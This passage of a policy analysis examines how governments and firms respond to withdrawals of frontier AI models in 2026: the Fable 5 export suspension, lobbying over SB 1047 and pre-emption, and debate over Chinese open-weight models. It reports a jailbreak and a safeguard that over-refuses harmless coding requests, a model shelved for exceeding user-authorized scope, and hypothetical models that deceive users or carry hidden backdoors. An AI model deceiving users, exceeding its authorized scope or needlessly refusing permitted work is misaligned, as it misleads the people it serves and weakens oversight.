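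Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained on the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Customers therefore got back a slightly worse product, which a careful firm would test again.

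Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first measure if weaker models can already do the same. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak in that report would score low on this measure.

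### Why the government changed its mind

At least four things could have led the government to relax the suspension. The letter matters most for predicting how customers will behave, but there is little direct evidence that it worked. Officials waited twelve days before relaxing anything. Their first step was to give the less protected model to customers on a government list, which was far from the open, evidence-based process the signatories wanted. None of the official statements quoted in the coverage mentions the letter, though an administration that gave way to public criticism would have good reason to credit something else.

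Anthropic's own negotiations fit the sequence of events better. Senior executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). The company was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute that a White House official called unrelated. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns, and both of Lutnick's later letters cited its commitments. In September he explained his renewed trust in the company by saying, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

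The new classifier was part of what the government had asked for. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes the key to the reversal as calming White House fears that bad actors could get around the models' guardrails. But the classifier can't explain why Mythos 5 came back first, since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and the jailbreak was in Fable 5. Control over the list of customers explains that better. The order was also about foreign nationals using the model, which a classifier doesn't prevent. After the reversal, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* still found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to deal with foreign access. Export control may have been the quickest legal tool for officials worried about the jailbreak.

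Competition with China was probably a background factor. Stamos argued that it was foolish to give up the best American models while Chinese ones were close behind, and a Commerce spokesman said the agreement kept the United States "the global leader in AI". But officials already knew about Chinese competition on June 12, so that alone can't explain why they acted differently on June 30. The damage from the ban did grow each week it lasted, and allied governments were complaining about their dependence on Washington.

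Nobody can fully separate these causes, because they overlap in time and content and there is no similar order without a letter for comparison. Anthropic argued on June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws, and the letter made the same argument two days later. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who criticized the government's response and then signed the letter. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic organized the letter, but officials would have heard much the same argument from both. Most plausibly, the government wanted concessions and lifted the order after getting them, and the letter made it a little easier for officials to accept Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor.

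### Stopping a model before release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. No firm had put the model in a product, so no requests failed and no company had to apologize to its customers. Redmarsh might have been disappointed, but it could not have shown a legislator any lease that the decision kept it from reviewing.

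Besides their timing, the two cases differ in that OpenAI shelved its own model, while the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. GPT-5.6 is a closer comparison because the same administration restricted it in the same month, also over its advanced abilities, but before the public had it. OpenAI released it on June 26 to a short list of approved partners. The prominent objection came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* as saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI had no customers who had lost the model and could object alongside it.

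Fable 5 gained such customers in three days of public use. Several widely used products offered it, and Anthropic could describe the order as "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". (That figure presumably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, since few models reach that many people in three days.) Before the June 9 release, the government could have asked for more testing and explained itself only to Anthropic, but afterwards it had to explain to security experts, allied governments and the press why they had lost access to the model.

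According to a source close to Anthropic, the company told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection. Anthropic, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers had also spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Amazon's researchers reported their technique within about two days of release. More testing beforehand might have caught it, and the early access that Anthropic has since promised would move more disputes to before release, when losing them would do the least harm. But some faults will always appear only after release, and the Fable 5 case, with three days of use, can't show how a year of use would change the politics.

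### Misuse and misalignment

The dispute over Fable 5 was about misuse, specifically whether people could get the model to help them attack computers. A government might instead remove a model for misalignment, which means pursuing aims its developer and users didn't intend, for example by deceiving them. Such a case would differ from the June episode in several ways.

Anthropic could fix Fable 5 without changing the model itself because it knew which requests led to the unwanted answers. It trained a classifier to catch those requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. A filter is little use against a model that hides what it is doing, so the developer of such a model may have to find the cause in its training before promising anything. Such a suspension could last for months, and firms could not move their agents to Opus 4.8 as readily as Notion did, because the same company trained it.

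The signatories' main argument would also lead to the opposite conclusion if the problem were deception. They argue that if a weaker model can find the same software flaws, banning the stronger one achieves little, and officials should relent. But if an agency found that both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 deceive their users, it would have a reason to remove both. Anthropic's proposed severity scale has the same limit. It gives a low score to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other models can do, which is sensible for misuse but would be a bad way to judge deception.

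Customers would also have less authority. Stamos and his colleagues understood software vulnerabilities at least as well as the officials they criticized. Most businesses have no expertise in detecting deception in a model, and the people who do mostly work for AI companies, universities and government institutes. Redmarsh could testify that its reviews had been accurate, but that would prove little about the model's behavior elsewhere. Some customers might not want the model back. The security experts were defending a tool that could help strangers attack other people, whereas Redmarsh would be asking for the return of an agent that reads the company's mail and might be lying to it.

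The provider might not side with its customers, either. Anthropic insisted from the first evening that the danger was minor, an argument repeated in the letter, but OpenAI's own tests found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

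## Startup and developer lobbying on frontier AI laws

Start-ups have permanent lobbyists, who warned about government-ordered shutdowns of AI models two years before security experts organized in a weekend to defend Fable 5. In August 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose bill SB 1047 would have regulated the developers of the largest models. The firm said that businesses relying on such a model "may suddenly lose access" if the state's attorney general ordered the developer to shut it down (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

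That fear could lead Redmarsh to lobby. The fear takes up one sentence of a 14-page letter that is mostly about companies that train or modify models. How much the start-up lobby would help Redmarsh depends on how often the lobby wins, and on whether it sides with Redmarsh or its funders when they want different things.

### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model, and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled, which is easy for a model behind an API.

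Under the clause, each developer had to write a safety protocol describing when it would shut a model down. Developers also couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model that misread leases would not have come close to that standard. The state could not shut down a model on its own, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction if he thought a developer was breaking the law.

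Redmarsh would have had no duties under the bill. A firm that adapted someone else's model counted as a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on computing for the fine-tuning, and Redmarsh's variant cost $120,000. But the variant would still have stopped when the provider shut the model down. (The final text defines a fine-tuned copy oddly. Below the computing threshold, it counts as a version of the original only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. This looks like a drafting slip, and no provider that had just pulled a model as unsafe would be likely to keep Redmarsh's variant running because of it.)

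The bill would also have helped Redmarsh. Developers would have had to publish their protocols, with some redactions, so Redmarsh could have learned in advance what would make its provider pull the model. The bill would also have voided any contract term that made customers take on the developer's liability under the law in exchange for access. But it wouldn't have required developers to give notice of a shutdown or provide a replacement model. They would only have had to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which would not have included lease reviews.

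### The campaign against the bill

In spring 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed mainly trade associations as opponents of the state's AI safety bill, and counted "a host of tech companies" among the supporters. Start-ups joined the opposition in June with an open letter from Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Over 140 companies signed, including some in health care and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Many of them probably built on other firms' models.

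The letter claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false" and "a scare tactic", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Andreessen Horowitz later made a narrower version of the claim. The draft required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and the firm thought nobody could safely swear to such uncertain judgments.

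The more serious fear was about open-weight models. Because a developer can't switch off downloaded copies, a strict shutdown duty might have kept it from releasing the model. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded, made this objection in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The bill's final text met the objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions didn't pose an unreasonable risk, and that could have been reason enough to keep the weights private. A start-up that had adapted an open-weight model would have kept its copy but might never have got the developer's next model.

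Start-ups that rent their models also had a less direct interest. A law that deterred some developers would leave these start-ups with fewer competing suppliers and higher prices.

At least one well-known downstream business wrote in support of the bill. Notion, the software company that later moved its customers' agents off Fable 5, argued that making application developers solely responsible for the safety of models they hadn't built would be "an unrealistic and crippling burden". Small European firms had made a similar case for rules on providers during the AI Act negotiations. According to the sponsors' press release, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the bill's supporters also included start-ups that develop or use AI.

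### What the opponents won before the vote

Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter on August 2, 2024, and the bill's text changed a good deal before the legislature passed it on August 28 and 29.

| Complaint in the letter | Text that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Officers certify risks under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a statement, with no mention of perjury |
| The law reaches firms that fine-tune models, whatever the cost | It reaches them only above $10 million |
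| A new state division can move the thresholds freely | No division; an agency can change the computing thresholds with a board's approval, but the dollar minimums stay |
| Courts can order "a full shutdown" or deletion | Courts can grant injunctions, with no mention of shutdown |
| The shutdown duty covers models outside the developer's control | It covers only models the developer controls |
| Developers need a shutdown capability before training | Unchanged |
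| Fines reach 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | Unchanged |

These were substantial concessions, but start-ups can't claim credit for all of them. Anthropic, a model provider, had asked in July for several of the same changes, including dropping the new division. The concessions did least to address the fear that firms dependent on a model might suddenly lose access to it. They removed the explicit power to order a shutdown, but an ordinary injunction against selling a model would have had the same effect on Redmarsh.

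In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because, it said, even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than that on training, including several it had funded. The start-ups it had in mind were therefore model providers or companies trying to become providers. At the time, the firm managed stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, and its recent investments included the French provider Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

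### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His position was close to the opposite of what the start-ups wanted, since a law written to meet his objection could have applied to Redmarsh.

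Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, California's frontier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. Start-ups had made the same argument. Larger companies and some members of his own party also opposed the bill. Meta and Google had written against it, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported, and OpenAI joined them in August. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Fortune (2024) listed prominent researchers among the critics, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li.

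The bill's sponsors claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters, though a sponsor's poll probably worded the question favorably. Olson would have expected the organized opponents to win anyway. Start-ups were useful to the opponents because a governor can more comfortably veto a bill to protect small firms than to protect Google. The start-ups' letter alone would probably not have been enough for a veto, and nobody can tell whether Newsom would have signed the bill without it.

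### The laws that passed

A year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Wiener's office named start-up founders among the bill's supporters, and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown clause, yearly outside audit and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

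The final version of SB 1047 already exempted almost all small firms, so the usual explanation, that frontier laws pass once they include such an exemption, does not alone explain why Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53. The bills differed more in what they required of large developers, and SB 53 followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had appointed. SB 53's revenue limit did address Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that a fixed computing threshold would eventually cover start-ups as computing power grew.

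In June 2025 the American Innovators Network, a new coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms, sent New York lawmakers a memo opposing the RAISE Act and planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The memo warned that such rules could get teachers and domestic-violence charities into legal trouble for using AI, but the RAISE Act applied only to large developers. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored a different AI bill, told the magazine that she had yet to see one that the industry would truly support.

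New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that month. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. The leading providers also accepted the frontier AI laws that Illinois and California adopted in 2026. They therefore had no reason to rally their customers against these laws.

### One national rule instead of fifty

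Coalitions that speak for start-ups have put more effort into pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They argue that the cost of complying with a law depends little on a firm's size. If ten states each passed a different law on using AI in contracts, and each law cost Redmarsh $15,000 a year in legal fees and paperwork, the total of $150,000 would be about 3 percent of its yearly margin. Harrow, the accounting software company, might pay several times as much and hardly notice. According to Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, small companies also can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers.

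This gives Redmarsh a better reason to lobby than most withdrawals do. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would save it $1.5 million, so a chance of success just under 3 percent would justify spending $40,000 on lobbying. But this reasoning applies only to laws on businesses that use AI, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024. SB 53 costs Redmarsh nothing directly. If a pre-emption bill covered both kinds of law, its supporters could cite Redmarsh's costs to justify removing rules that bind only its supplier.

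In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The National Venture Capital Association gave the moratorium its "strong support" in its *State AI Moratorium Letter* (2025), on behalf of investors and "the entrepreneurs they support". The American Innovators Network also backed it in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, citing start-ups' limited budgets. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

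By November 2025, House Republicans were trying again to block states from enforcing AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a narrower bill that would block some state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the change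 as one in a series of setbacks for the industry.

The industry did better in Colorado, whose law put duties directly on businesses that use AI. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The change benefited downstream businesses, though the company that sued was a model provider.

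In November 2026 the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. At a debate the following week, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, said that conflicting rules could lead some services to leave states where compliance was too hard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, responded to the idea of a three-year block by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported both remarks.

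### Leading the Future in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 to secure light regulation and one national rulebook. The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* lists its first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway, and Perplexity, an AI search company.

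Perplexity is the one donor on that list resembling a downstream business, because it builds partly on other companies' models. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Perplexity gave $100,000, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $125 million the network had raised by the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million by the election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

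The rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic. Neither network got much of its money from companies that pay to use others' models. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

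The network lost support because of the victory. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Conway said he wouldn't give again. In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates the network backed won, but many were in safe seats. Its affiliates' largest spending on a close general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Byron Donalds, whom the network backed with over $2 million, was elected governor of Florida after supporting state AI rules that its funders opposed.

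Other factors also shaped these results, so they don't show how voters judged AI money. Democrats gained seats across the country, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger about data centers, which have little to do with frontier laws. The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve close races that White (2026) counted in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but much of that money came from the crypto industry.

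Leading the Future has a poor record in close races, but it could still help stop Congress from creating a power to order dangerous models off the market. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majority there at 56 to 44. The fund would have more trouble stopping the use of a power that already exists, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 offline.

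### Who belongs to the coalitions

The American Innovators Network claims to represent "Little Tech", meaning start-ups and entrepreneurs. It quotes Luther Lowe of Y Combinator as saying at its launch that "six or so huge companies" shouldn't dictate policy, and no leading provider is a member. By April 2026 it listed 31 partners (American Innovators Network, 2026). Three are investors or their programs: Andreessen Horowitz, its start-up program Speedrun, and Y Combinator. Another three mainly supply the AI industry: Scale AI (training data), Anyscale (software for running models) and Exowatt (energy). At most 25 are downstream businesses, and some of those, such as the drone maker Skydio, develop their own models.

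Most of its members could be firms somewhat like Redmarsh, but Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many of them, including Sourcegraph, Descript and Slingshot AI. An investor usually wants what the companies it partly owns want. Their interests can differ when a rule helps Redmarsh at its supplier's expense, as SB 1047's ban on shifting liability would have done. Redmarsh could only gain from that clause, while an investor that also held shares in Mistral and xAI would have gained on some holdings and lost on others.

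The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) brought more than 40 founders and small-company leaders to Washington in May 2026. ACT's *40+ Startup CEOs and Entrepreneurs Come to D.C. for Annual Advocacy Conference* (2026) lists their companies, most of them very small. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the group's funding. ACT's priorities for 2026 included AI, app-store regulation and age checks, and Apple has a large stake in the last two.

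Surveys could show whether founders agree with the people who speak for them. The closest survey comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns for a national standard. In 2025, it found that 65 percent of small-business owners worried about the cost of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points in a year, according to Retail Dive. This supports the coalitions' complaint about fifty sets of state rules. It doesn't show what founders think of laws on frontier developers, because the question didn't separate those laws from ones that small firms have to obey, and most of the owners were not founders of AI start-ups.

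In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took small-business leaders to Congress to explain why AI must stay accessible (*Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill*, 2026). On June 3, nine days before the government suspended Fable 5, participants in a discussion sponsored by the American Innovators Network worried about confusing laws and slow access to new AI tools, according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026). If an agency withdrew a model from everyone, these groups already have the staff and contacts to complain on Redmarsh's behalf, though so far they have used them mainly against rules that would cost money every year.

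### Europe's delay

European lobbying for delay involved more firms that use AI. In July 2025 more than 40 companies signed a letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, covering its duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The signatories included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas, which buy far more AI than they sell. But Mistral also signed, and one of its investors, the venture capital firm General Catalyst, led the initiative behind the letter. CCIA's European branch, whose members include Google and Meta, had called for a pause the week before.

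The Commission refused within days, and the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which apply to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. The resulting law, the Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, days before most of those duties would have begun. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

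The companies got part of what they wanted, but the Commission had other reasons to postpone the duties. The technical standards that firms needed to comply were late, and Sweden's prime minister had asked for a pause before the companies wrote. The postponed duties apply to the makers and users of particular systems, where the cost to ordinary businesses is easiest to show. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's power to request the withdrawal of a general-purpose model.

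## Opposition to restrictions on many models at once

By the earlier calculation, a well-prepared Redmarsh would lose about $142,000 if one provider withdrew and about $4.4 million if every frontier model were withdrawn at once. This suggests that real firms would fight a broad restriction much harder than the loss of one model. Nobody has imposed a general pause that would test this, but Americans argued over two broad restrictions in 2026. Some officials wanted to limit the use of Chinese open-weight models, and staff at the leading AI companies wanted a way to slow the development of new frontier models.

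Many kinds of people objected to these ideas, but only the objections of downstream businesses can be used to test the prediction. Rival developers, investors and subscribers may object for reasons that have little to do with losing a model their work runs on.

### The Little Tech Association's letter

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the model's weights on July 27. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report that American officials were considering security warnings and limits on government purchasing to discourage firms from using such models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a license.

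On July 22 the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 companies, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick and White House science chief Michael Kratsios not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight AI. Its members include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter. The founders called a ban a tax on intelligence. They argued that American start-ups would pay more and have less choice, while foreign competitors would keep using the cheap models and the largest American providers would face less competition. They also valued control, because a start-up that runs its own model can ignore a provider's price rise and a rural hospital can keep patient records on its own machines.

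The association cited a survey of founders linked to Y Combinator in which almost half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Nobody has checked the figure independently, and it covers open-weight models from any country. Chinese models handled nearly 60 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese state outlet 环球网 in *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026). OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most firms, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

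Suhail Doshi, a member of the association and founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that a ban would make "hundreds of companies" shut down immediately, as quoted in Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. That is plausible for a firm that spends most of its income on tokens. Suppose a start-up earns $100,000 a month and spends $15,000 of it on a Chinese model. If an American closed model cost six times as much, the ratio reported for 2025, the bill would be $90,000, leaving too little to cover salaries.

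Redmarsh would survive a ban on Chinese models. If it had cut its $8,000 monthly bill to a sixth by moving to one, a ban would add about $80,000 a year to its costs, plus up to $180,000 for another migration. That is about 5 percent of its yearly margin. Whether Doshi's "hundreds" is accurate therefore depends on how many start-ups have much thinner margins than Redmarsh, and on whether American open-weight models could replace the Chinese ones. One possible substitute, Reflection AI's Beam, didn't come out until October.

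### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on its own computers, the model became unavailable everywhere within hours. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model this way, because firms download the model's files and run them on machines they own or rent, without contacting the developer again. If the developer later finds a fault, it can take down its download page and publish a warning, but the firms' copies keep working, as do any copies other people have posted elsewhere.

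Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, draws the same contrast with Fable 5 and argues that controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies would be one chokepoint for American users. Most of the firms in the Y Combinator survey that relied on open-weight models ran them through American providers or on their own hardware. A government could order the hosts to stop within days, but it would have to find the firms that run the models on their own machines, or rely on them to obey.

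The Little Tech Association argued against a ban because anyone abroad could go on copying the weights at almost no cost. It wanted measures that the government could observe and enforce. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, who wouldn't obey the ban, but it is much weaker if the aim is to protect the firms themselves from a faulty model, because the ban then has to reach only law-abiding firms.

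### The security case for limits

Cotton (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick a week after the founders did. He warned that Chinese developers might build backdoors into their models and that audits offer only limited assurance. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under particular conditions, such as writing insecure code when the prompt mentions a certain company. He cited research finding that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American, and he objected to military contractors using Cursor, whose coding agent was built on Kimi.

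Running a model on American machines keeps a firm's data away from China but wouldn't remove a backdoor, because a backdoor is in the weights. Cotton also worried about dependence on Chinese models, citing an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on them. That seems high compared with the founders' own survey, although the estimate could include firms that use a Chinese model for only one minor feature.

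Two House committees spent seven months investigating Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. In November they reached similar conclusions, recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their report did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered an attack or a leak because of a Chinese model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to notice.

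The founders and Cotton disagreed less than their language suggests. The association accepted that agencies could set stricter requirements for Chinese-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure, as long as hosting or fine-tuning public weights inside the United States didn't trigger those requirements. Cotton asked for a ban on contractors' use, not on all commercial use.

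### What the administration decided

By late November 2026 the administration had not stopped ordinary businesses from using Chinese models. It took narrower steps:

- On October 19 it ordered federal agencies to stop using the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as reported by Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*.
- On November 16 it tightened the rules on foreign data centers that let Chinese companies use American chips remotely, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This limits what Chinese developers can train and leaves American users of their models alone.
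- It was also considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill that would stop federal agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models. A section of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including fine-tuned versions of those models. If Redmarsh used a fine-tuned Chinese model to review leases for a federal agency, it would have to change the model or lose the customer.

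The letter probably didn't prevent a ban. Politico's sources, as relayed by Herald Business, said senior officials had discussed the subject on the Monday night, two days before the founders wrote, and had not seriously considered an outright ban. But three people told Reuters that the disclosure plan was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. So officials seem to have considered how businesses would react, as Culpepper and Thelen would expect, although the administration also disliked regulating AI and was trying to keep a trade truce with China.

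The case supports the prediction about breadth, with reservations. The removal of Fable 5 led to a letter from 126 individual security professionals, while a mere rumor of limits on Chinese models brought nearly 200 companies together. But the two protests differ in more than the number of models at stake, because those companies had spent months or years building on cheap models, while Fable 5's customers had had it for three days.

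Larger companies also spoke up, for more varied reasons. About two dozen organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24, and 235 had signed by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban on open-weight models in the name of safety after what had happened to Fable 5. TechForge (2026) lists early signatories including Nvidia and Dell, which sell the hardware that firms need to run their own models.

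Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, reacted differently when Reuters asked about the disclosure plan, saying that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese ones through American providers. Airbnb, a large company with several suppliers, apparently preferred to play down its dependence on Chinese models rather than defend it.

### The calls to slow frontier development

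On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down, but weren't asking anyone to do so yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

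On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, agreed the same day. The providers that an industry-wide slowdown would bind now supported one, at least in principle, so they had no reason to recruit their customers against it.

Smaller AI companies objected that a freeze would protect the leading ones. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, said that whoever had the strongest model on the day of a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown arranged privately would be "not a neutral safety policy". The AI search company Perplexity recommended skepticism whenever a company asks for regulation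 that protects its own position. These statements appear in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of freeze. Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. If everyone stops training, it will still be six months behind when the freeze ends. If the rule only bars models more capable than today's best, the institute can keep training and, at the leaders' old pace, catch up in about six months, so the leaders would lose their advantage.

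| Objector | What it opposed | Kind of objector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most members of the Little Tech Association | A ban on Chinese open-weight models | Probably downstream businesses |
| ServiceNow (business software) | Limits on open-weight models | Downstream business |
| Meta, Mistral, OpenAI | Limits on open-weight models | Rival developers |
| Nvidia, Dell | Limits on open-weight models | Hardware suppliers |
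| Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | Limits on open-weight models | Investors |
| Perplexity | Limits on open-weight models, and a freeze | Partly a downstream business |
| Cohere, Institute of Foundation Models | A freeze | Rival developers |
| Four subscribers | An agreement to slow down | Consumers |

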